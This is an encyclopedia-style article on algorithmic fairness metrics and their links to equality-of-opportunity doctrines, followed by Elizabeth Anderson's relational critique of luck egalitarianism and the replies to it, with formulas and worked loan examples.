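# Relational Equality and Equality of Opportunity in Algorithmic Fairness: Elizabeth Anderson's Critique and Its Uses

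## What do fairness metrics measure, and why are they read as equality of opportunity?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research in computer science, law and philosophy on whether institutions treat people fairly when they use software to help make decisions. The field took shape in the 2010s, after banks, employers and courts had begun to sort people with rules that software learns from past cases. Such rules can carry old discrimination forward even when nobody intends it. Most researchers assess fairness by comparing how often a rule approves, rejects or misjudges the members of different groups. To explain why the comparison matters morally, they usually appeal to equality of opportunity, the family of doctrines on which unequal results are acceptable if people had a fair chance at the better ones.

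The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that equality is primarily about how people relate to one another, and only secondarily about who has how much. Philosophers call this kind of view relational equality. Since 2022, several authors have used it to criticize the usual ways of measuring fairness in algorithms. Their criticism applies to both the metrics and the doctrines of equal opportunity that people use to defend them, though the metrics and doctrines are less closely connected than they seem.

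### Five metrics

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that maps facts about a person to a score or decision. A lender's classifier might take in an applicant's income, debts and repayment record and return the estimated chance, between 0 and 1, that she will repay. The lender then picks a cut-off and approves everyone above it. A fairness metric is a statistical or causal condition that a classifier must meet to count as fair. It compares results across a sensitive feature, which is a trait such as race or gender.

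Hiding the sensitive feature from the classifier does little good because other data usually reveal it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Researchers therefore test the results instead, and they have proposed many ways to do so. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" and catalogued the tests in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. Five metrics cover most of these tests. In the formulas below, $A$ is the sensitive feature, with values 0 and 1 for two groups; $Y$ is the outcome being predicted, with 1 for an applicant who would repay; $\hat Y$ is the decision, with 1 for approval; and $R$ is the score.

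Statistical parity, which many authors call demographic parity, holds when both groups receive approvals at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity from earlier work. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, if one group defaults more often, demographic parity rules out even a classifier that predicts every default correctly.

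Equalized odds, their own proposal, compares people who turn out alike. Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups (the true positive rate), and so must applicants who would default (the false positive rate):

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y),\quad y\in\{0,1\}$$

A perfect classifier always passes the test, but an imperfect one passes only if it works equally well on both groups. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit because it shifts the burden of bad prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can improve the predictions by collecting better data.

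Calibration, or sufficiency, runs in the other direction. It starts from the score and looks at what happens afterwards. Among people with the same score, the same share must turn out to repay, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=0)=P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=1)$$

Some authors also require the share to equal the score, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. For a yes-or-no decision, the counterpart is predictive parity, which requires approved applicants in both groups to repay at the same rate. Predictive value parity extends the comparison to rejected applicants.

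Checking these three metrics requires only a table of groups, decisions and outcomes, not knowledge of how the classifier works or why the groups differ. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious". They proved that two situations with different causes and different intuitive verdicts about fairness can produce exactly the same table, so no oblivious test can tell them apart. Two further metrics use information beyond the table.

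For individual fairness the units are persons. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, take as their principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. Their classifier $M$ gives each person $x$ a probability of each outcome, and they assume a measure $d$ of how much two people differ for the purpose at hand. The gap in treatment may never exceed the gap between the people:

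$$D\big(M(x),M(x')\big)\le d(x,x')$$

If $d$ puts two loan applicants 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. The formula can't be applied until someone specifies $d$, and *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what it means for two people to be similar. One proposal is to ask a human arbiter. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition ensures statistical parity only when the two groups are close together as measured by $d$.

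Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, which the survey *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) describes as a set of background variables $U$, a set of observable variables and the functions that connect them. Given an applicant with features $x$ from group $a$, one infers her background variables, changes her group to $a'$ in the model, lets the change run through everything that group membership affects, such as her schooling or her address, and computes the decision again. The classifier is fair if the probabilities stay the same:

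$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid X=x,A=a)$$

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes the idea that a woman should get the classification she would have got had she been born a man.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that applicants count as qualified if they would repay it. The first group has 50 qualified applicants and the second has 20. A classifier approves 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants in each group.

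| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and approved | 5 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 45% | 24% |
| Qualified share of those approved | 89% | 67% |

The example is built to satisfy equalized odds. It fails statistical parity, since 45% of the first group and 24% of the second get a loan. It also fails predictive parity, because 40 of the 45 people approved in the first group repay, compared with 16 of the 24 approved in the second.

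No clever adjustment repairs all of this at once. To bring the second group's 67% up to 89% while still approving 16 of its 20 qualified members, the lender could afford only 2 mistaken approvals among the 80 unqualified. The false positive rate there would be 2.5%, against 10% in the first group, and equalized odds would be gone. To reach statistical parity by raising the second group's approvals to 45, the lender would have to approve at least 25 people who will default. The general rule is a line of algebra. Write $p$ for the share of qualified people in a group (its base rate), $t$ for the true positive rate and $f$ for the false positive rate. The qualified share of those approved is then

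$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the fraction also differs, unless the classifier approves nobody who is unqualified. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this for risk scores with a cut-off. Her example was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics and makers had argued over it in 2016, citing different metrics.

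Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores without any cut-off. They start from calibration in its stronger form and from two balance conditions: qualified people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must unqualified people. All three hold together only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. A short calculation shows why. If $v$ is the average score of the qualified and $w$ that of the unqualified, a calibrated score must average out to the base rate, so $pv+(1-p)w=p$, which rearranges to

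$$(1-p)\,w=p\,(1-v)$$

Balance means that $v$ and $w$ are the same in both groups. Two different values of $p$ can then satisfy the equation only if $w=0$ and $v=1$, that is, if every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even nearly satisfying the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result holds whether a loan officer or software assigns the scores.

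So anyone who uses a metric has chosen it over others, and needs a reason. The choice depends partly on whose position one takes. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, who has to act on a score, while equal error rates tend to matter more to the applicant, who is deciding what to do herself. Philosophers have taken both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* lists Brian Hedden as a defender of calibration, on the ground that a score should be equally good evidence whoever is being scored. Lily Hu replies that an imperfect score, even if calibrated for men and women or for Black and white people, will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people. On the other side, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King look at how many false positives a classifier makes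 for each false negative, and treat a difference between groups as a first sign that somebody cares less about one of them. Ben Green and Lily Hu doubt that the theorems are about fairness at all. They think that calling a clash of statistics an "impossibility of fairness" confuses measures of fairness with fairness itself.

### The doctrines

Most attempts to supply the missing reason appeal to equality of opportunity. Binns argued that "fairness" in this literature is best understood as a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian ideals. Computer scientists have invoked equality of opportunity more often than any of the others. Some versions of it are more demanding than others.

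Formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", means that anyone may compete for a position and that the judges consider only relevant qualifications, not how people acquired them. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) illustrates this with a standard example from Bernard Williams. A society gives its best positions to warriors and lets every child compete, but only the children of warriors get enough food and training to win. The positions therefore stay within the warrior caste, even though the contest is open and the judges are honest.

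That society would violate John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. The remedy lies in schools, nutrition and training long before the contest begins. Rawls still allows talent to affect people's prospects, although nobody deserves to be born with it.

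Luck egalitarians go further, holding that inequalities are unjust when they come from brute luck, which a person could not have chosen to avoid, and acceptable when they come from responsible choices, including gambles knowingly taken (option luck). Luck and choice are hard to tell apart, however, because people with better luck also find it easier to make an effort. To address this, the economist John Roemer proposed sorting people into types by their circumstances, such as parental income, and measuring each person's effort by her rank within her own type. A student at the 80th percentile among poor students counts as having tried as hard as one at the 80th percentile among rich students, whatever their raw marks.

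Binns infers from luck egalitarianism that a classifier that uses facts people never chose, such as a relative's criminal record, would be objectionable even if those facts had no connection with race. He notes that this is hard to apply in practice because the data lenders and courts hold seldom show which parts of a person's life were chosen.

Counterfactual fairness can conflict with luck egalitarianism, even though the two seem a natural match because nobody chooses her race or sex. The poster *Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes an internship that requires fluent Spanish. Every student could have taken a Spanish class, but only some did. Many Hispanic students are fluent anyway because they speak Spanish at home. If the employer selects by a language exam, the exam violates counterfactual fairness, because some Hispanic applicants who pass would have failed had they grown up in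 another ethnic group. But the applicants who fail could have taken the class, so a luck egalitarian has little reason to object on their behalf.

The doctrines share a form that explains why fairness metrics are easily read as equality of opportunity. Each doctrine allows certain factors (qualifications, talent and ambition, or choice) to affect how people fare and forbids all others from doing so. The group metrics have the same form. Each holds something fixed (the true outcome, the score, or nothing) and requires that group membership make no further difference.

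A coincidence of names has added to the impression. Hardt and colleagues, who quote a White House report's call for "equal opportunity by design", gave the name "equal opportunity" to a weakened form of equalized odds, which covers only the qualified:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=1)$$

This metric requires equal true positive rates in a single decision, which is different from the doctrine of equality of opportunity. The loan example satisfies it because 80% of qualified applicants in each group get a loan. It would still be satisfied if the lender approved half of the unqualified applicants in one group and none in the other. More importantly, the metric takes the number of qualified applicants in each group, 50 and 20, as given. Suppose that 30 more members of the second group would have been qualified had they gone to decent schools. A follower of Rawls would object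 on their behalf. Under the metric, they count as unqualified, and true positive rates can be equal even if the lender approves none of them.

### From metrics to doctrines

The most exact attempt to connect the two comes from Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. They borrow a model from economics. A person's circumstances $c$ are everything for which it would be wrong to hold her accountable. Her effort $e$ is everything for which it is right to do so; the word is a label, and may cover talent too. A policy $\phi$, together with $c$ and $e$, produces a distribution of utility, written $F^{\phi}(\cdot\mid c,e)$. Rawlsian equality of opportunity then says that people who make the same effort face the same distribution, whatever their circumstances:

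$$F^{\phi}(\cdot\mid c,e)=F^{\phi}(\cdot\mid c',e)$$

The luck egalitarian version replaces $e$ with Roemer's rank $\pi$, the person's place among people in her own circumstances:

$$F^{\phi}(\cdot\mid c,\pi)=F^{\phi}(\cdot\mid c',\pi)$$

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference between the Rawlsian and luck egalitarian formulas with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three, and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian formula, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects because they have the same amount of education. Under the luck egalitarian formula, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben because each has the most education among applicants of their gender, and she may have better prospects than Bob.

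To apply this to classifiers, they treat the classifier as the policy and the sensitive feature as circumstance. They replace effort with $D$, the utility a person ought to receive given what she is accountable for. From here on, $A$ denotes the utility she actually receives, not the sensitive feature. They want to equalize the difference, $U=A-D$, which is the windfall or loss caused by the classifier's errors. What this requires of a classifier depends on how $A$ and $D$ are defined.

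| Metric | What a person ought to get ($D$) | What she gets ($A$) | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | the same for everyone | the decision $\hat Y$ | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | the true outcome $Y$ | the decision $\hat Y$ | Rawlsian |
| Accuracy parity | the same for everyone | the squared error $(\hat Y-Y)^2$ | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | the decision $\hat Y$ | the true outcome $Y$ | luck egalitarian |

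To derive equalized odds, let $D=Y$ and $A=\hat Y$. The Rawlsian formula then requires that among people with the same $D$, here the true outcome $y$, the distribution of $U=\hat Y-y$ be the same in both groups. Since $y$ is fixed, the distribution of $\hat Y$ given $Y=y$ must also be the same in both groups, which is equalized odds. For statistical parity, let $D$ be a constant. Everyone then falls into one class, and the formula requires equal approval rates. Accuracy parity, which requires that the classifier be right equally often in both groups, follows when $D$ is again constant and what people receive is the squared error. Heidari and colleagues criticize accuracy parity because it doesn't distinguish an employee whom the classifier overpays from one whom it underpays.

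Predictive value parity does not fit the Rawlsian formula, because $D$ is then the classifier's own prediction, and a person's effort in the Rawlsian sense must be independent of the policy. Heidari and colleagues therefore use ranks. They argue that with $D=\hat Y$ and a yes-or-no decision, only two ranks exist, approved and rejected. Holding rank fixed then means holding $\hat Y$ fixed, so $Y$ must have the same distribution in both groups among the approved and among the rejected.

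That last derivation is weaker than the others because it treats "approved" as the same rank in both groups, although in the loan example the approved are the top 45% of one group and the top 24% of the other. At the 60th percentile, a person in the first group gets a loan and a person in the second does not. These two people are equals on Roemer's measure, but predictive value parity never compares them. The match with luck egalitarianism therefore holds only if one measures rank very coarsely.

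Heidari and colleagues argue that each metric carries a moral assumption about the people it covers, and that anyone who uses the metric should check that assumption. They do not recommend any one metric. Using equalized odds means assuming that people with the same true outcome deserve the same, which is doubtful where past injustice has affected the outcome itself. Using predictive value parity means assuming that people with the same predicted risk deserve the same. Drunk-driving law works this way, since it punishes drivers for the risk they ran and treats it as brute luck which of them hit somebody. This makes the conflict between the two metrics somewhat less troubling, because they rest on different views of what people are accountable for. Usually at most one of those views is right in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both metrics satisfied.

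Heidari and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that the wrong choice does harm. They trained a linear model to predict the rate of violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 101 features. The protected group was the communities where more than half the residents were not white. The researchers defined a utility function for each kind of community and trained the model to maximize the worse-off group's average utility, subject to a limit on error. This is close to a welfare-based standard. For comparison, they trained a second model with an existing method that controls the gaps in over- and under-prediction between groups. The second model closed those gaps quickly but did very badly on the worse-off group's utility. As the permitted error grew, the gaps in their own model widened and the utility rose. They report the results as curves, without numbers.

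They call the damage "devastating", but the experiment does not support that word. They acknowledge that they made up the utility functions for illustration. Oddly, these functions would also ordinarily make the white neighbourhoods the worse-off group, whose welfare the method protects. If $y$ is a community's true safety and $\hat y$ is the prediction, a mostly white community has utility $1+0.5\hat y y-0.5\hat y$ and a mostly non-white one has utility $1+3\hat y y+2\hat y-y$. An accurate prediction of 0.6 gives 0.88 and 2.68, and with any accurate prediction the first number is at most 1 and the second at least 1. The experiment does show that closing error gaps and raising the lowest average utility are different goals, but not what either would do to people who are actually disadvantaged.

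### Past merit or future promise

Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, reject most of this mapping. They object that Rawls's principle is about people's chances over a whole life and the institutions that shape those chances, so a condition on one decision by one bank cannot satisfy it. They accept Heidari and colleagues' account of Roemer, but deny that statistical parity, equalized odds or accuracy parity has anything to do with Rawls. The classification is not well settled, since a year earlier they had listed statistical parity and equalized odds among the ways computer scientists put Rawls's principle into code.

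In their own scheme, Khan and colleagues distinguish fair contests, which concern a single decision, from fair life chances. They also distinguish looking backward, to what people have achieved, from looking forward, to how they will do. Formal equality of opportunity is a backward-looking view of a fair contest, in which the prize goes to whoever has the qualifications. Khan and colleagues pair it with calibration and predictive parity, since people with equal scores then count equally. They take the forward-looking view of a contest from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls it "formal-plus". If rich students can pay for coaching, an admissions test will overrate them and underrate the poor, and a fair contest on this view corrects for that to find the people who will do best. Khan and colleagues pair this view with equal error rates.

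Luck egalitarians and Rawlsians also disagree about what fair life chances require. Luck egalitarians correct for past bad luck, while Rawlsians also consider the next contest. Suppose a rich student and a poor student are at the same percentile within their own groups. A luck egalitarian college would admit both and do nothing more. A Rawlsian college would also give the poorer student tutoring and a scholarship, because otherwise she would have to work much harder to do equally well.

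On this reading, the theorems of 2016 and 2017 describe a moral conflict. A contest cannot both reward past achievement fairly and estimate future success fairly if the contestants have not had fair life chances. Khan and colleagues take unequal base rates as the sign that life chances were unfair, and conclude that researchers should stop perfecting single contests and look at what happens before and after them. Privilege turns into qualifications before a contest, and the winners then get the training and experience that help them win again. In a later book on racial integration, Anderson called the result "discrimination laundering". An employer may not refuse to train women or Black workers, but may lawfully pass them over because they lack the training.

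The diagnosis of single contests is persuasive and does not depend on the theorems, which fit the scheme less well. Predictive parity concerns how many approved applicants will repay, which is as much about the future as anything in equalized odds. One can call it backward-looking only by reading the score as a record of past merit. The conflict between the metrics also does not require unequal life chances, because a difference in base rates produces it whatever the cause. In lending or policing the cause is often injustice, but Kleinberg and colleagues include medical tests among their examples, and a disease may be more common in one group than in another for reasons that nobody would call unfair.

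Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) make more modest claims in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the field's standard textbook. Their chapter *Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes three views of equality of opportunity according to who has to act. On the narrow view, a decision-maker should treat people alike if they are alike now. On the broad view, which they trace to Rawls, society should ensure that people of equal ability and ambition can do equally well over their lives. On the middle view, the duty stays with the decision-maker, but she should discount differences that come from past injustice, as when a university takes account of an applicant's school in judging her marks.

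The views also differ in who pays. Under the narrow view nobody does, since better criteria serve the decision-maker's own ends. Under the broad view taxpayers pay. Under the middle view the particular university or employer pays, and it may never see a return because the people it trains can leave. At its extreme, the middle view would have a bank lend to someone who cannot repay but could have done so in a more just world. How far to take the view depends, in Roemer's phrase, on "when the competition starts". Many people would discount the advantages of an applicant who is eighteen but not those of one who is forty-five.

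Barocas and colleagues then look for statistical counterparts and find only rough ones. Individual fairness corresponds to the narrow view. Statistical parity somewhat resembles the broad view, if one assumes that differences in ability and ambition cancel out between large groups, but equal approval rates today need not lead to equal lives later. They regard calibration as little more than a sanity check, since a classifier that gives everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated but useless. They have the most difficulty with equal error rates, which they connect loosely with the middle view. When a lender or a court wrongly rates many members of one group as high-risk, the burden spreads to families and neighbourhoods and may keep the group disadvantaged. But better data may not make error rates equal. If one group holds less secure jobs, and borrowers default mainly when they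 are unexpectedly laid off, the errors will stay unequal however good the classifier is. Barocas and colleagues conclude that "none of the statistical criteria are strongly anchored in normative foundations", but they also reject the view that the criteria have no moral content.

One of their reasons for caution concerns more than opportunity. All the group metrics stay the same if a random half of one group never applies. In the loan example, suppose half of the second group stay away because the bank's staff treat people like them with contempt. Of the 50 who still apply, 10 are qualified, and the classifier approves 8 of those and 4 of the other 40. The approval rate is still 24%, the share of approved applicants who are qualified is still 67%, and equalized odds still holds.

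Under doctrines of opportunity, the missing loans can count as lost chances, but on a relational view the contempt is itself wrong because it ranks some people below others. Binns mentions the relational view in passing, citing Anderson for the idea that unequal shares may be acceptable as long as citizens have equal political and democratic status.

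## What did Elizabeth Anderson object to in luck egalitarianism, and how was she answered?

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that the leading egalitarian philosophers of her time had mistaken what equality is for. They wanted to compensate people for undeserved bad luck, whereas she thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression, which people inflict on one another. Nearly all luck egalitarians accept that a state must treat all its citizens with equal respect and concern, a principle that one of them, Ronald Dworkin, made famous. Anderson argues that their theory fails this test because it abandons people whose choices turn out badly and insults the people it helps.

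### Whom she attacks

Anderson coined the name "luck egalitarianism" for this theory. Its premises are that people should receive compensation for undeserved misfortune and that the compensation should come only from the undeserved part of other people's good fortune. She applies the name to the views of Dworkin, Richard Arneson, G. A. Cohen, Eric Rakowski, Philippe Van Parijs, Thomas Nagel and John Roemer.

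Luck egalitarians disagree about what people should have equal amounts of. Dworkin and Rakowski say resources. Van Parijs wants everyone to have the same real freedom, and would pay an unconditional basic income to provide it. In the work Anderson criticizes, Arneson argues for equal opportunity for welfare, meaning that on reaching adulthood, each person should face a range of possible lives that promises as much welfare as anyone else's. Cohen argues for equal access to "advantage", a mixture of welfare and resources.

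Dworkin's version is the most elaborate. He imagines castaways who use equal numbers of clamshells to bid for everything on an island. The division is equal when nobody would rather have someone else's bundle, which he calls the envy test. An auction can't share out health or talent, so he adds a hypothetical insurance market. The state should pay blind people the amount of cover that people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk of blindness. Beyond this, people live with the results of their own gambles.

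Several of these theories are doctrines of equal opportunity, and Anderson treats them as such. Critics had complained that equality rewards irresponsible people, and luck egalitarians answered by asking only for an equal start. But she does not reject every form of equal opportunity. She wants careers to be open to talents, and objects to the glass ceiling that keeps already privileged women out of top jobs. She also thinks people are entitled to the education they need to develop their talents. *Fair Opportunity in Education* (2007) later defends a similar standard, that every child with the potential should get schooling good enough to prepare her for college. She does not count John Rawls as a luck egalitarian, although she finds his rule that income inequalities must benefit the worst off too demanding. Her critique therefore applies to Roemer's method of ranking people's effort within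 their own type, but not to formal equality of opportunity or Rawls's fair equality of opportunity.

Dworkin denied that he was a luck egalitarian. Carl Knight (2013), in *Luck Egalitarianism*, dates the denial to 2003, when Dworkin was answering Samuel Scheffler, whose critique was close to Anderson's. The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Good Luck Unfair?* summarizes the exchange. Scheffler objected that an autocrat could impose Dworkin's economic scheme without making the society egalitarian. Dworkin replied that citizens are not truly equals unless they also have an equal economic stake, and that political and social equality are no more fundamental than this. He had some ground for refusing the label, since his insurance scheme makes up for bad luck only as far as people would have insured against it. But Anderson's critique still applies to him, because he held that people who gamble from a fair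 starting point and lose have no claim to help in the name of equality, which is the first position she attacks.

### The uninsured driver

Anderson's best-known case is about an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. Witnesses tell the police he was at fault, the police tell the paramedics, and the paramedics leave him to die by the road. A luck egalitarian can object that nobody should judge fault at the scene of an accident. So Anderson moves the case to a hospital, where the driver is on a respirator and a court has found him at fault. On Rakowski's doctrine, he still has no claim of justice to further treatment. If he survives but loses his sight, the post office must admit the guide dogs of people born blind but may turn his away. Arneson had taken the same view of people whose disabilities are their own fault.

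Prudent people can fare as badly. Rakowski would refuse disaster relief to people who build on a flood plain or near the San Andreas fault, since they could have lived elsewhere. A mother who has had a run of bad luck may have to drop some of her insurance to buy food, and if she then falls ill, the loss counts as the result of her choice. Anderson calls such doctrines "starting-gate" theories, which secure fair shares at the start of life but hardly limit how far a person can fall afterwards.

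Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005) replies that none of the people Anderson names would leave the driver to die. Dworkin favours tax-funded health care, Arneson compulsory pension saving, and Van Parijs a basic income. Even Rakowski allows that there may be sound paternalistic reasons to make people insure themselves. Roemer's proposal about smokers with lung cancer concerns how to split the bill between patient and state, and he does not discuss what should happen to a patient who can't pay.

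This is mostly right about what these philosophers would do, but Anderson had reported several of these safety nets herself. She objected that they do not follow from the theory, so a state that withheld treatment from the driver might be unkind or unwise but would do him no injustice. Knight comes close to agreeing when he writes that luck egalitarianism here "gives way to urgent need". He is a pluralist, for whom correcting for luck is one value among several and others can outweigh it. A pluralist does not abandon the driver, but she has to explain when need outweighs correcting for luck, and she has to find that explanation outside luck egalitarianism.

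In an online symposium on the article at Brown University, Thomas Christiano (1999) tries to help such people without abandoning luck egalitarianism. Suppose two people with the same resources take the same risk, and one wins and the other loses. They made the same choice, so only luck separates them, and a luck egalitarian should object to the difference. Similarly, two people may enter a profession without knowing whether they have a talent for it, and one may turn out to have none. No luck egalitarian thinks their choice makes the resulting inequality just.

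Dworkin had argued that if winners must compensate losers, nobody can lead a life of risk. Christiano grants this for people who enjoy gambling, but argues that most people run risks only because they can't foresee how things will turn out, and would lose nothing they value if society softened the consequences. Efficiency is a reason to let investors keep some of their winnings, but not to leave anyone destitute. The economist Marc Fleurbaey's *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (2006) likewise argues that nobody should bear responsibility for being lucky or unlucky.

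Anderson (1999), replying to the symposium that December, found Christiano's argument compelling as a criticism of luck egalitarians, but not of her. She added that his softer theory leaves open how badly off people may become when equality is weighed against efficiency. She holds that they may not become so badly off that they can no longer stand as equals in society. Christiano's argument also supports the driver less than it supports other gamblers, because it compares people who took the same risk, and the driver took one that insured drivers did not. Christiano thinks this difference matters. If an insured and an uninsured patient are both getting worse and the ambulance can take only one, he thinks it would be unjust to toss a coin.

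The case for considering responsibility is strongest when there isn't enough help for everyone who needs it. Richard Arneson (1999), in the same symposium, describes a park service that can send a rescue team to only one of three parties: schoolchildren caught in a blizzard, climbers who knowingly took a dangerous route, or tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings and drank on the way. He stipulates that the park is about to close, so the decision cannot affect how future visitors behave. He thinks it plain that the children have the best claim, and infers that choice and recklessness weaken the claims of the others. But Arneson also counts the children's youth as a separate reason to save them, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of responsibility. Comparing the tourists with sober adults caught in the same blizzard would be a better test.

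Anderson grants much of the point. She allows rescuers to help people who followed the rules before people who abused them. But if there are enough rescuers, she thinks they must also rescue the climbers and the tourists, and can fine them later.

Anderson does not extend this to organs. David Sobel (1999), the third contributor, doubted that she would refuse to put a patient with a congenitally bad liver ahead of a heavy drinker who had ruined a healthy one. She would give the liver to whoever stood to gain more years of life, because otherwise hospitals would have to decide whether the smoker or the overeater had lived worse, and dying people would have to compete over their virtue. Sobel also imagined a man who sells the wheelchair the state gave him and spends the money on alcohol. Anderson would let the state demand a sign of good faith before helping him again, provided that he can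 still regain its help. So her position allows officials to penalize the abuse of a known rule, but not to rank citizens by how well they have lived. This is less absolute than her position in the 1999 article, where she promised the conditions of freedom to all citizens however imprudently they behave, with an exception only for crime.

### Dangerous work and unpaid care

Anderson objects that luck egalitarianism can deny help to people who are injured doing work that others need. Firefighters, police officers, farmers, fishers and miners run high risks of injury, and Rakowski classes their injuries as option luck because they chose the job. On this view, a conscript who loses a leg would be entitled to support, but a volunteer might have to pay for his own rehabilitation. Anderson responds with Cohen's principle that a reason for a policy must still be convincing when any member of the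 economy gives it to any other. People who eat the fish and use the metal cannot convincingly tell an injured worker that the risk was his own affair, because he took it on their behalf.

Anderson's objection about carers is more fundamental. People who look after small children or a sick parent earn little or nothing for it, and most of them are women. A carer may then depend on a man's wage, which exposes her to exploitation and violence. Rakowski treats her poverty as the result of a way of life that she chose, perhaps from conviction, and that others need not subsidize. Roemer, explaining the views of Arneson and Cohen, wrote that society owes people no compensation for their moral views. Van Parijs's basic income would go to her but also to surfers who prefer not to work, so it would have to stay low enough to keep people in their jobs. Anderson calls the result "egalitarianism for egoists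 alone". The theory protects people who take on no duties to others, although everyone depends on care at some time in life, and many fathers can work full time only because a mother is doing their share of the caring.

One answer, which Knight's 2013 survey attributes to Dworkin and several others, is that carers choose less freely than it seems. A sexist upbringing and a sexist division of labour push women into unpaid work, and women choose neither, so luck egalitarians already condemn the result as brute luck. This answer applies to a great many carers, but it applies less well to a man who had every option and gives up a good salary to nurse his father. A luck egalitarian could count his sense of duty as bad luck too, but that would again treat a moral obligation as an expensive taste, which is what Anderson objected to.

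In his 2005 article, Knight concedes that luck egalitarians had not come to terms with feminist criticism of markets, and he proposes paying carers for the social value of their work. He argues that no market is natural, so the state may adjust the market for care until carers earn more than buyers would pay them. This would help carers, but the reason for it has little to do with luck. Carers would receive the money because other people benefit from their work, a reason Anderson had already given.

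Thaysen and Albertsen (2016), in *When bad things happen to good people*, stay closer to the original theory. They describe a brick falling towards a stranger. A passer-by can push him out of the way, but only by taking the blow herself. Standard luck egalitarianism gives her no claim to compensation, since she knew what would happen and chose it. Thaysen and Albertsen reply that she did not create the injury but only changed who suffered it, since someone would have been hurt whatever she did. They conclude that people should be held responsible for disadvantages they create, but not for those they merely shift onto themselves.

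A carer is like the passer-by, because without her the dependant would have suffered through no fault of his own and luck egalitarians would have owed him compensation. Paying her instead therefore imposes no net cost on anyone else. The same principle must also apply to good fortune. If a man leaves a bag of ownerless money on the ground and a robot transfers it to the only other person in the world, the two must share it equally, even though the first man could have picked it up. Thaysen and Albertsen accept this result as plausible.

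Their principle fits some of Anderson's cases better than others. It suits a daughter who nurses her father, and they suggest that it may extend to firefighters, police officers and doctors. It is harder to apply to parents, who chose to have the child who now needs care, or to a miner, whose accident does not save anyone else from having one. It also addresses only part of her complaint. They read her as objecting mainly to how money is distributed, with too little going to carers, and acknowledge that they leave aside other points the case raises. Anderson also objected that a carer lives at the mercy of whoever earns the wage. Whether a payment would change that depends on its size and on who controls it. Her own proposals include giving carers a right to a share of their partner's pay and changing social norms so that men do their part of the caring.

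### The letters from the State Equality Board

Luck egalitarians do help the victims of brute luck, but Anderson imagines the letters a State Equality Board would send with the cheques. The board tells disabled people that their defects make their lives less worth living, so the able will give them something extra. It tells people with little talent that the productive will let them share in what superior abilities have earned. It regrets that the ugly and awkward are "so repulsive to people around" them that nobody wants them as a friend or partner, and hopes the money will console them.

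Anderson's objection would hold even if the board never sent the letters and kept its reasons secret, because people would still have a claim on others for being inferior in some respect, not for being equals. She distinguishes compassion, which responds to suffering, from pity, which compares the sufferer with oneself and judges her inferior. The Red Cross shows compassion when it helps all the victims of a war, including the aggressors. Luck egalitarians want to close gaps even where nobody is suffering, and they reserve their help for the blameless, so she concludes that their attitude is pity. The worse-off would have to argue from envy, since Dworkin's test of a fair distribution is that nobody envies anyone else's share.

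The charge of envy is the weakest in Anderson's article. Dworkin's envy test checks whether shares are equal, and "envy" here means only that someone would prefer another person's bundle. Knight points out that people's entitlements rest on the principle of equality behind the test, whether or not anyone feels resentment.

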